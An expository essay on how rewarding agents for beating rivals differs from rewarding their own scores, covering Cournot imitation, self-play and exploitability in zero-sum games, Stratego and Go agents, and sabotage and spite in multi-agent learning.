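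Imitation keeps a player from falling far behind its opponent, but it doesn't guarantee a good score. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Duersch and colleagues' version, each driver gets 3 points if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Against an imitator who starts by swerving, an opponent who wants a high score will swerve forever, and both will get 3 in every round. An opponent who wants a lead will go straight and win the first round by 4 to 1. The imitator then goes straight too, and both get 0 in every later round. The imitator never falls more than 3 points behind in either case, but its own score depends on whether the opponent wants a high score or a lead.

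An imitator can lose every round of rock-paper-scissors, so its deficit can grow without limit. If it starts with rock, the opponent plays paper. The imitator then copies paper and meets scissors, copies scissors and meets rock, and the cycle repeats. For games with finitely many actions, Duersch and colleagues prove that an unlimited loss is possible exactly when the game has a set of actions in which each action loses to another in the set.

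If a game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, copying winners may never lead to an unbeatable strategy, even when one exists. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) adds a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors that beats the other three. An imitator that copied this action once would be safe. But an imitator learns only the actions it sees, so an opponent can keep it going round the cycle by never playing the fourth.

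### Learning from one's own results

Suppose again that both plants make 0.2 and one tries 0.3. If it compares its profit with its rival's, it sees that it earns 0.03 to the rival's 0.02 and keeps the higher output. But if it compares its profit with what it earned before, it sees a fall from 0.04 to 0.03 and goes back to 0.2.

*An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) tested both comparisons in simulated Cournot markets, using genetic algorithms, which breed new candidate solutions from those that have done best so far. For social learning, each firm had one output rule, and the algorithm bred new rules from those of the more profitable firms. For individual learning, each firm had its own collection of rules, tried them in the market, and bred new ones from those that had earned it the most. Markets converged to the competitive output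 under social learning, but under individual learning they converged to the Cournot equilibrium, in which each firm maximises its own profit.

Arifovic and Maschek (2006), in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, questioned the result because both kinds of learning had led to the competitive output in earlier simulations by Jasmina Arifovic. Vallee and Yildizoglu trace the disagreement to how a firm judges rules it has not just used. In Arifovic's approach, the firm calculates what each rule would have earned at the last market price. This leaves out the effect of the firm's own output on the price, so selling more looks attractive as long as the price is above the cost of another unit. The firm then moves to the competitive output without copying anyone.

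Vallee and Yildizoglu ran their own simulations with 20 firms, a price of 256 − *Q* and a cost of 56*q* + *q*² for each firm. These formulas give the following benchmarks.

| | Cournot equilibrium | Competitive output |
|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | 8.70 | 9.09 |
| Price | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| Profit per firm | 151 | 83 |

Raising output by less than 5% nearly halves the profit. Some profit remains at the competitive output because each extra unit costs more to make than the one before. Firms that judged their rules at the last price quickly went to the competitive price. Firms that judged them by profits actually earned generally reached the Cournot price if they tried their rules for 50 or 100 rounds before breeding new ones, although those that always used the rule that looked best tended to cut output too far. With only one round, they had difficulty learning how their own output affected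 the price. All the firms started with outputs between or very near the two benchmarks, so the simulations show which direction each kind of learning moves output, but not whether firms that started far from both benchmarks would reach either one.

Memory can also protect profits when firms do copy each other. *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* (Alós-Ferrer, 2001) models imitators that remember at least one earlier period and copy the most profitable output they remember. In the long run, they can settle at any output from the Cournot level to the competitive one.

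The two-plant market shows why there are so many possible end points. If both plants make 0.2 and one tries 0.3, the best profit either remembers is still the 0.04 they each earned at 0.2, so both return to 0.2. If both make 0.25, they earn 0.025 each. A plant that then tries 0.3 earns only 0.015, so both return to 0.25. A plant that tries 0.2 instead raises its profit to 0.03, but its rival, still at 0.25, earns 0.0375, so the first plant copies the rival and goes back to 0.25. Memory therefore stops plants from drifting up to the competitive output, but does not bring them back down once they are there.

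Selection can even raise profits above the Cournot level if it acts on rules for responding to a rival instead of on fixed outputs. In *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, Dixon, Wallis and Moss simulated duopolies in which each firm's output depended on the other's output in the previous round. Selection among these rules pushed strongly towards collusion, with both firms restricting output to keep the price high.

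### Experiments with people

People can copy a rival, learn from their own results or think ahead. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) tested which they do in *Imitation of Successful Behavior in Cournot Markets*, by having 126 people in Barcelona run simulated firms. Groups of two or three played 22 rounds, choosing whole-number outputs from 8 to 32, and earned money in proportion to their profits.

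The experimenters varied how difficult the decision was. In the easy version, players had a table of the profits for every combination of outputs and as much time as they liked. They saw their rivals' outputs but had to look up their profits. In the hard version, they had one minute and an awkward list of prices and costs, while the screen showed every firm's profit and marked the most successful output with asterisks. In the hardest version, the experimenters also took away the list of prices. The figures below are average outputs per firm in the last two rounds, which paid ten times as much as the others.

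| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cournot equilibrium | 20 | 22 |
| Competitive output | 30 | 30 |
| Easy | 18.2 | 23.7 |
| Hard | 23.4 | 24.3 |
| Hardest | 22.4 | 26.4 |

Markets became somewhat more competitive when the decision was harder and imitation was easier, but they did not reach the competitive output. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend conclude that people are reluctant to imitate. In the hard three-firm market that ended nearest to 30, one player never copied the previous round's most successful output, and another copied it twice in 21 opportunities. The third did so six times, but in four of those cases the most successful output had been the player's own.

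The averages for two firms are weaker evidence than they look. The middle of the permitted range was 20, the same as the Cournot output, so confused players choosing at random would have averaged about that much too. The harder versions also changed two things at once, giving players less information about the market and showing them more of their rivals' profits.

Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler separated these two changes in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999). Information about rivals' outputs and profits made markets more competitive, while information about demand and costs made them less so. In 2007 Jose Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler found that people who saw their direct rivals' results produced more than those who saw the results of people in the same position in other markets. Of these two groups, only direct rivals can have succeeded by hurting the observer.

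In the later experiment with unequal fixed costs, Apesteguia and colleagues found that the competitive output still predicted people's behavior well, even though the theory no longer singled it out. Imitation may be strongest at the start, since Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that people tended to imitate at first but learned not to over a long run of play.

Bosch-Domènech and Vriend also ran one session that tested the contest prize itself. Eighteen people played the easy two-firm version, with the profit table and no time limit, but only the player with the higher profit in each round was paid. The prize was 100 pesetas in most rounds and 1,000 in each of the last two, and players who tied shared it. In the last two rounds, every player chose 30 units, and nobody made any profit on their sales. When players with the same table were paid in proportion to their profit, they chose 18.2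 units on average, and no one went above 22.

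## Self-play in two-player zero-sum games

Schaffer's paradox cannot arise in a two-player zero-sum game. The prize ruins the owner of the two plants because the managers can destroy profit that neither of them receives, and a zero-sum game has no such profit. As in matching pennies, a player who scores *u* has a margin of 2*u* over the rival, so rewarding the margin is equivalent to rewarding the score. The associated zero-sum game is therefore the original game with every payoff doubled. Spite is also impossible, because whatever a player gives up goes to the rival.

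The scores don't have to add up to zero, as long as their total is fixed. Chess tournaments award 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, so two opponents always share one point. A player who scores *u* then has a margin of 2*u* − 1, which still increases with the score.

Rewarding only the win is equivalent to rewarding the score only if the score records nothing except wins, draws and losses. This is true of chess but not of poker. A poker player who wins one chip in each of nine hands and loses 20 in the tenth has won 90% of the hands but lost 11 chips overall. A rank-based reward for each hand would encourage this way of playing, while a reward based on chips won or lost would not.

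### What a minimax strategy guarantees

Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be player 1's expected score when the players use the policies π₁ and π₂. Player 2's expected score is then −*J*. Player 1 can judge each policy by how it does against the worst possible opponent, and choose the policy for which this worst case is best:

max over π₁ of [min over π₂ of *J*(π₁, π₂)]

A policy that achieves this maximum is a minimax strategy. By von Neumann's theorem, player 2 has a policy that holds player 1 to this number, which is called the value of the game. Two minimax strategies, one for each player, form a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium of the game gives the players the same scores, so they cannot end up in a bad equilibrium when a better one exists, as the couple choosing between the opera and the football can.

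If the game treats both players alike, its value is zero, because both can guarantee the same average score and they cannot both guarantee a positive one. A minimax strategy therefore does not lose on average against any opponent, and no other strategy guarantees more.

Most board games favour one side, often heavily. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) calculated the values of several small games in which the players cannot see each other's moves. In a version of tic-tac-toe, the first player can secure an average score of about 0.67, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In a version of Hex on a 3×3 board, the first player can win every time. A designer can make the contest symmetric by having each agent play both sides equally often.

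An unbeatable policy is a natural goal for a designer who doesn't know which opponents the agent will face. As Rudolph and colleagues point out, maximising the average result requires a known mixture of opponents, which may be impractical to identify and may not even exist. The plant managers could avoid falling behind and still earn nothing, but in a symmetric zero-sum game, a player who doesn't fall behind is guaranteed at least the score of a draw.

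### Safe play against weak opponents

An unbeatable strategy can still miss easy gains. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%, and that a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so always playing paper earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round. The table compares this strategy with others.

| Strategy | Average against this opponent | Average against the worst opponent |
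|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | 0.4 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.4 | −1 |
| Equal odds | 0 | 0 |
| Equal odds in half the rounds, paper in the rest | 0.2 | −0.5 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to play all three actions with equal probability. It earns 0 on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. To earn more, a player has to favour some action, which an opponent can notice and exploit. If capability means the average score against a fixed panel of weak opponents, a player who has studied the panel will do better than the minimax player.

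This matters less in games with more ways to blunder. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that lost to the other three. Playing the original three with equal probability would still be unbeatable, and it would win every time the opponent chose the fourth. Chess, Go and poker have many such mistakes. Rudolph and colleagues note that in complex games, a policy that is close to unbeatable tends to win reliably in practice.

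### Measuring how far a policy is from unbeatable

The distance from unbeatable play has a standard measure, exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues define it for a pair of policies, one for each side of the game:

expl(π) = [max over π₁′ of *J*(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of *J*(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

The first term is the most any opponent could score as player 1 against π₂. The second, with its minus sign, is the most any opponent could score as player 2 against π₁. Exploitability is the average of the two, which is what a worst-case opponent would score by playing each side half the time. It is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each action with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, the opponent who favours rock has 0.4, and a player who always chooses the same action has 1.

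The worst-case opponent knows a player's policy but not the hidden information. In poker, such an opponent would not see the player's hand but would know how the player behaves with every possible hand, according to study co-author Samuel Sokota in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026).

Calculating exploitability exactly means working through the whole game, so researchers had mostly done it for very small games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that do it in under two minutes for five larger games, the largest with about 29 billion states. For Go and Stratego, which are far larger still, researchers can freeze an agent and train an adversary against it. If the adversary wins 75% of the games and loses the rest, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.5. If the adversary fails, the agent may still be exploitable by a better one.

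### Why self-play can go round in circles

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version of an agent to beat the latest one. This can fail completely in rock-paper-scissors. If the first version always plays rock, later versions cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. Every version beats its predecessor in every round, yet the exploitability is always 1. Some learning algorithms cannot avoid this failure because they always choose the action with the highest estimated value and so cannot randomize between actions.

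Policy gradient methods can mix actions. They adjust the probabilities a little at a time, in whichever direction raises the expected reward. But small steps alone do not prevent circling, as matching pennies shows. Let *x* be the row player's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and let *y* be the same difference for the column player. The row player's expected payoff is *xy* and the column player's is −*xy*. If both players take steps of size η in the direction that helps them, then

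*x* becomes *x* + η*y*, and *y* becomes *y* − η*x*

At the equilibrium, both numbers are zero. Each step multiplies the squared distance from it, *x*² + *y*², by 1 + η², which is 1% growth when η = 0.1. The players therefore circle the equilibrium and drift slowly outwards until one of them always shows the same side.

The harm from such circling depends on the game. In 2019, David Balduzzi and colleagues showed that a symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part, in which some agents are simply better than others, and a cyclic part, which works like rock-paper-scissors. Suppose agent X beats agent Y by an average of 0.6, Y beats Z by 0.6, and X and Z are level. Each agent's rating is its average score against all three, counting 0 against itself, so X gets 0.2, Y gets 0 and Z gets −0.2. The difference between two agents' ratings is the transitive part of the result between them,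 and the rest is the cyclic part.

| | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Y against Z | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Z against X | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

In the last column, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all by the same amount. Simple self-play would work in a purely transitive game, because a version that beat its predecessor would also do better against everyone else. In a purely cyclic game, every program would have a rating of zero, and beating the last version would be no sign of progress. Most games are in between. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that, in many real games, cycles are most common among players of intermediate skill and rarer among the very best.

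### Playing against the past

One remedy is to train against all earlier versions instead of only the latest. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all previous ones. To play this average, an agent picks one of its earlier policies at random before each game and uses it for the whole game. The exploitability of the average tends to zero in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

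In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock still switches to paper, but it has to play paper several times before scissors becomes the best response to the whole history. Its runs of the same action get longer, while the proportions of the three actions become more equal. The exploitability of the average policy falls to 0.3 after 10 policies, 0.08 after 100 and about 0.026 after 1,000. This convergence is slow, and in a large game each new policy requires a full run of reinforcement learning.

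The double oracle method treats the choice among the same collection of policies as a small game, finds an equilibrium of that game, and trains the next policy to beat the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, it needs only three policies. With rock and paper in the collection, the equilibrium is to play paper, and the best response is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability, which no policy beats. But in large games, double oracle can also require many rounds.

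A third family of methods, counterfactual regret minimisation, has each player track how much better other actions would have done in each situation. The average of the resulting policies also approaches an equilibrium. These methods are usually faster than the other two families, but harder to combine with neural networks.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, with a method related to fictitious play. AlphaStar's main agents trained in a league, against themselves and a selection of past agents weighted towards those they had trouble beating. The league also contained exploiters, which trained only to find weaknesses in the other agents so that the main agents could learn to fix their own. The exploiters did not need to play well against a range of opponents. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official ladder.

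### Holding the policy back

Regularisation deals with the circling directly, by adding a small pull towards a reference policy. In the matching pennies example, suppose that each step also pulls both players towards equal odds with a strength of α:

*x* becomes *x* + η(*y* − α*x*), and *y* becomes *y* − η(*x* + α*y*)

The squared distance from the equilibrium is now multiplied by (1 − ηα)² + η² at each step. With η and α both equal to 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, so the players still circle but move inwards about as fast as they previously drifted outwards. If the steps are too large, the pull is too weak to stop the outward drift. With η = 0.3 and the same α, the squared distance grows by 3% a step.

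The equilibrium of matching pennies is to play heads and tails with equal probability. In other games, the pull toward the reference policy leaves the learned policy somewhat away from equilibrium, so designers weaken the pull during training or keep updating the reference.

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy gradient methods already contain what is needed. One common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the expected reward, limits the size of each change to the policy, and usually adds a bonus for randomness, which acts much like a pull towards choosing every action with equal probability. Researchers had used PPO mainly as a weak baseline in games with hidden information, often with a smaller bonus than such games seem to need.

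To test this, Rudolph and colleagues carried out 7,000 training runs with 350 combinations of settings, which took more than 345,000 hours of processor time. They compared three policy gradient methods with four specialised ones, based on fictitious play, double oracle, regret minimisation and regularisation, and measured exploitability exactly in all five games. None of the specialised methods outperformed the policy gradient methods. According to MIT, the policy gradient agents also won when the two groups played each other.

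The comparison is unusually thorough, though Sokota had earlier developed one of the policy gradient methods, and four of the five games are played on a nine-square board. It doesn't show that simple self-play is safe, because the successful runs needed careful tuning and the methods include the same features that stop the players in matching pennies from drifting outwards.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in a much larger game, a real-time strategy game in which most of the map is hidden. Straka and Schmid replaced the population of opponents used in earlier work with a generic policy gradient method, and their agent reached first place among more than 5,000 players. It won 946 of 1,147 ranked games. Against the two highest-rated humans, it won 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

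When information is hidden, even an unbeatable policy loses some games, because its guarantee applies only to its average result. The 67 losses are therefore not evidence that a person had found a weakness.

### Stratego

Stratego is a much-studied test of these methods. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which can be done in about 10³³ ways, and learns the rank of an enemy piece only when two pieces meet. Players therefore have to bluff, which requires mixing strategies. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) presented DeepMind's DeepNash as an agent whose style of play converges to a Nash equilibrium. It used self-play with regularisation. According to the self-play survey by Zhang and colleagues, it reached third place among the expert players on the Gravon gaming site, which is a high human level but not a superhuman one.

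In November 2025, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues announced Ataraxos, an agent they describe as "vastly superhuman", in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. *Nature* published the work in September 2026, according to Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, while DeepNash played about 34 times as many. According to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), the researchers kept its strategy from cycling by making large changes early in training and small ones later. This fits the matching pennies example, where a weaker pull is enough to keep the players from drifting outwards when the steps are smaller.

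The Ataraxos network that arranges the pieces learned only from whether each arrangement won or lost, according to notes on a lecture by Sokota that chrisg777 (2025) posted under the paper's title. A second network learned to predict the ranks of the opponent's pieces from how they had moved. Before each move, Ataraxos uses these predictions to generate several plausible versions of the board, plays out its candidate moves in each, and compares the results. Training took 16 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days. The makers of Ataraxos estimate that its training cost a few thousand dollars, while DeepNash's would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

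Ataraxos then won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, losing one and drawing four, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. It also won 38 of 40 games against challengers at the 2025 world championship, as InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports.

The match with Niemeijer is the better test of whether Ataraxos is hard to exploit. Niemeijer knew that the agent's strategy was fixed and could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. But 20 games give one person little time to search, while an adversary trained to exploit the agent can play millions.

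### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Researchers have trained such adversaries against Go programs and found that the programs, which play far better than any human, were easy to beat. This looks like the reverse of Schaffer's paradox, in which the two managers are unbeatable but earn nothing.

In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97% of its games, even when KataGo used enough search to be far stronger than any human. The exploitability of that version was therefore at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Yet human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. It won because KataGo misjudged certain ring-shaped groups of stones, a mistake that people easily learn to avoid. The adversary beat KataGo, KataGo beat the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary, so the three formed a cycle.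 Self-play had not uncovered the mistake, presumably because KataGo's copies had not learned to exploit it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the training games from positions like those in the attack. The versions trained this way defended well against the original adversary but not against new ones. Tseng and colleagues trained one new adversary with 6% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, and it beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games by exploiting a quite different mistake. Another used a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions before each move, far more than the 64 or so that are enough for superhuman play.

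For their second defence, which resembled a small league, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. The resulting program played at a professional level but had the same weakness.

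Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. An agent whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may have little reason to explore, and can settle on a way of judging groups that fails for rings. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The nine rounds gave KataGo a different kind of opponent and were still not enough. But nearly all the adversaries used variations of one attack, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a more varied league would achieve.

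### Strong play and perfect play

Nobody knows what perfect play looks like in Go, so an adversary can show that a program has a weakness but can't show how many others remain. In smaller games, a solver can check every move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used AlphaZero's method to train programs on two such games, Connect Four and Chomp.

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. The first player can always win on a board with more than one square. Suppose the first player starts by taking only the bottom right square. If the second player had a winning reply, the first player could have made that move at the start instead. This proves that a winning first move exists, but not which move it is.

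On a square board, the first player can win by leaving only the top row and the left column, then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. Other rectangles have no such simple plan. The program played the sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards perfectly, but on 9×10 and 10×11 boards its first move was a mistake in all 60 games on each board.

Kong and colleagues also trained a second version with the solver's best moves as an additional target. The table compares the two versions. The last column uses 56 Connect Four positions and about 35 positions on each Chomp board, all reached by random moves.

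| | Perfect games out of 60 | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, self-play only | 0 | 79% | 59% |
| Connect Four, with solver | 0 | 85% | 77% |
| Chomp 9×10, self-play only | 0 | 61% | 50% |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver | 34 | 95% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, self-play only | 0 | 47% | 40% |
| Chomp 10×11, with solver | 60 | 100% | 83% |

In Connect Four, the program trained by self-play alone made its first mistake, on average, at about the second move. Some of these mistakes may be harmless, since the solver ranks a quick win above a slow one. But in the game that Kong and colleagues show in detail, the advantage passes back and forth between the players, which could not happen if both played perfectly.

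Rewarding a player for beating a copy of itself helps explain why such mistakes persist. In the Connect Four games, the player to move was in a theoretically lost position 814 times, and won in 117 of those cases because the opponent failed to take advantage. Training then treats the lost position as a good one. However, such wins were even more common for the version trained with the solver, 150 out of 863, although that version chose the best move more often. Misleading results therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Kong and colleagues suggest that more search during training might also help, but they did not vary the amount of search.

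## Relative reward when agents can hurt each other's scores

In a zero-sum game, an agent can hurt a rival only by gaining as much itself. In a market or a shared orchard, an agent can also hurt its rivals at its own expense. A reward for beating rivals therefore conflicts with the designer's goal if the designer wants high absolute scores.

Relative reward can give an agent a reason to refuse help, just as it can give it a reason to do harm. Suppose A could let B reach more trees by opening a gate, without losing any apples itself. A has no reason to keep the gate shut if its reward is its own apples, but it does if its reward is its margin over B, because B could use the extra trees to reduce that margin.

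### A weight on the rival's score

A designer can also choose a reward between the absolute score and the margin. In the two-plant market, let manager 1's reward be the profit of plant 1 minus *w* times the profit of plant 2:

π₁ − *w*π₂ = (*q*₁ − *wq*₂)(1 − *c* − *q*₁ − *q*₂)

With *w* = 0 this is ordinary profit-seeking, and with *w* = 1 it is a reward for the margin. With *w* = −1 each manager maximises the two plants' total profit, as a cartel would. The best output for manager 1 is the one at which a small change no longer alters the reward:

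1 − *c* − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ + *wq*₂ = 0

Manager 2 faces the same condition with the outputs swapped. When both plants make the same amount *q*, the condition becomes 1 − *c* = (3 − *w*)*q*, so

*q* = (1 − *c*)/(3 − *w*)

and each plant earns (1 − *c*)²(1 − *w*)/(3 − *w*)². The table gives the results for a unit cost of 0.4.

| Weight *w* | Output per plant | Profit per plant | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
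| −1 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.0288 | 0.1152 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |

As the weight increases, output rises and profit falls, slowly at first and then faster. The owner loses about 4% of the profit at a weight of 0.1, 28% at 0.5, and 80% at 0.9.

Even a small weight has some effect. At the ordinary equilibrium, a manager who makes 0.01 units more loses 0.0001 of profit, while the rival loses 0.002, twenty times as much. This step is therefore worthwhile for any weight above 0.05, and smaller steps are worthwhile for smaller weights. The same reasoning applies outside markets. At an equilibrium, an agent has already made every small change that would improve its own score, so another small change barely lowers that score. Its effect on the rival's score need not be close to zero.

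In some games, however, spite can raise scores. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) studies games in which all players put the same weight on each other's payoffs. Milchtaich found that when the equilibrium is stable, gradually increasing spite either lowers the players' payoffs or leaves them unchanged, but when it is unstable, more spite can raise them. An equilibrium is stable, roughly, if a player's best reply to a rival's small move away from it is to move less far in the same direction or to move the other way. In his example, a Cournot market with an unusual demand curve has two equilibria, and more spite lowers profits at the stable one and raises them at the unstable one.

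The market with a straight demand curve has only one equilibrium, and it is stable. If one plant makes 0.01 units more, the other's best reply is to make 0.005(1 − *w*) units less. Unstable equilibria are also less of a concern in training, because agents that adjust step by step tend to move away from them.

### More than two agents

With *n* firms, suppose that each one's reward is its own profit minus *w* times the average profit of its rivals. The same calculation gives

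*q* = (1 − *c*)/(*n* + 1 − *w*)

At *w* = 1, total output is at the competitive level, 1 − *c*, for any number of firms. When there are many firms, ordinary profit-seekers already produce close to this amount, so the weight makes little difference. At a unit cost of 0.4, raising *w* from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 to total output with two firms, but only about 0.006 with a hundred.

As the number of firms rises, the damage shrinks in absolute terms because there is less profit to destroy, but it grows as a share of that profit. A weight of 0.5 destroys 28% of the profit with two firms, 45% with ten and nearly 50% with a hundred.

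Overproduction hurts every rival, because they all sell at the same price. Harming only one rival does less for an agent's relative reward as the number of agents grows. In the orchard example, when A fences off the best trees, A loses three apples and B loses six. If B is the only rival, A's margin grows by three. If A's reward is its margin over the average of its rivals and the fence hurts only B, the margin stays the same with two rivals and shrinks with more.

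If the only prize is for first place, an agent in second place can win it by hurting just the leader, however many other agents there are. Such a prize can also reward gambling. Suppose ten agents can each safely pick 10 apples, but one of them can instead take a gamble with a 20% chance of 11 apples and an 80% chance of none. If the other nine play safe, gambling raises its chance of the prize from 10% to 20% but lowers its average harvest from 10 apples to 2.2. Rewarding agents for their margin over the average score would discourage the gamble.

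With three firms, there is no safe output for a first-place prize either. An equal share of the competitive total is 0.2 units each. A firm that produces 0.2 never earns less than the average of its two rivals, by the same argument as for two plants. But if one rival produces 0.3 and the other produces nothing, the price is 0.5. The firm that produces 0.2 then earns 0.02, which is above its rivals' average but second to the 0.03 earned by the larger producer.

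Rewarding each agent for its margin over the others' average makes the rewards add up to zero, as in chess. With three agents, this does not restore the guarantees of two-player zero-sum games, because two agents can combine against the third. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reports that forming such an alliance is often a social dilemma, in which each partner is tempted to leave the effort to the other. Standard reinforcement learning agents trained independently failed to form alliances, but they did better in a simple model of economic competition when they could sign contracts with each other.

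### Sabotage

Economists have studied the same problem among employees. Edward Lazear argued in 1989 that a prize for the best worker rewards harming colleagues as well as working. A simplified model shows why. Two workers each produce *e* units and destroy *s* units of the other's output. Worker 1's lead is

(*e*₁ − *s*₂) − (*e*₂ − *s*₁) = (*e*₁ + *s*₁) − (*e*₂ + *s*₂)

One unit of sabotage therefore adds exactly as much to the lead as one unit of work.

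Suppose *e* units of work take a worker *e*²/2 in effort and *s* units of sabotage take *ks*²/2, so a higher *k* makes sabotage harder. If luck also affects the result, every extra unit of lead raises the chance of winning. Let *m* be the value of that extra chance, which increases with the prize. Each worker chooses *e* = *m* and *s* = *m*/*k*. After sabotage, each has *m*(1 − 1/*k*) units of output left. If sabotage is as easy as work, *k* is 1 and nothing is left, however large the prize. If *k* is 4, a quarter of the output is lost.

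Lazear concluded that firms should narrow the gap between winners' and losers' pay when workers can sabotage each other. In this model, with *k* = 4 and a firm that must compensate its workers for their effort, the best prize is 60% as large as it would be without sabotage.

Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm tested this in 2010 with people who prepared letters for posting. A prize made people work harder when colleagues had no say in the result. When colleagues assessed each other's work, they marked each other down more when there was a prize, and worked less because they expected to be marked down.

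An artificial agent doesn't need to be compensated for effort, but its time is limited. While A is knocking down B's fruit, it isn't picking its own.

### Learning agents that care about each other's scores

Reinforcement learning agents can find the ordinary equilibrium of a Cournot market. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes simulations of two firms with a price of 10 − *Q* and a unit cost of 1, where each firm produces 3 units in equilibrium. The firms used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and had no memory of earlier rounds. Over 20 runs, they settled at an average of 2.95 units and a profit of 9.1 each. The simulations compared learning algorithms and did not vary *w*, the weight on the rival's profit, so they did not test the formula's prediction of 4.5 units each and no profit at *w* = 1.

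Few experiments make that comparison. Researchers who include others' scores in an agent's reward usually want more cooperation, so they choose weights that make agents kinder. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) allowed only preferences that never favour harming others. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) varied the reward from purely selfish to purely social, and found that less social agents shared rewards more fairly and were sometimes also more efficient. Concern for others therefore does not always raise scores in practice, even where theory recommends it.

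A dislike of inequality can also produce spite. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use a standard version in which an agent loses reward both for being ahead and for being behind. If an agent with score *x* trails a rival with score *y*, and its penalty is α times the gap, its reward is

*x* − α(*y* − *x*) = (1 + α)*x* − α*y*

This is equivalent to a weight *w* of α/(1 + α) on the rival's score, or 0.5 when α is 1. Mohamed and colleagues note that an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to punish others who take more, for instance by firing a beam at them in a game about sharing apples. Such punishment can protect a shared resource, so spite may sometimes raise the group's score in the long run.

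Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did include a competitive agent. Its weight *w* on the average score of the others was about 0.27. It trained with a selfish agent and three kinder ones in a game where five players eat mushrooms:

| Mushroom | Effect of eating it |
|---|---|
| Red | 1 point for the eater |
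| Green | 0.4 points, shared among all players |
| Blue | 0.75 points, shared among the other players |
| Orange | −0.1 points for the eater, and each red mushroom disappears with a probability of 25% |

Eating an orange mushroom also freezes the player for 15 steps, so a selfish agent gains nothing directly from it. The competitive agent benefits from removing any red mushroom that another player would have eaten, because the loss lowers the others' average by 0.25, which is worth about 0.07 of its own points to the agent. If we ignore the 15 steps and the red mushrooms that the agent might have eaten itself, eating an orange mushroom benefits the agent once the map holds about six red ones.

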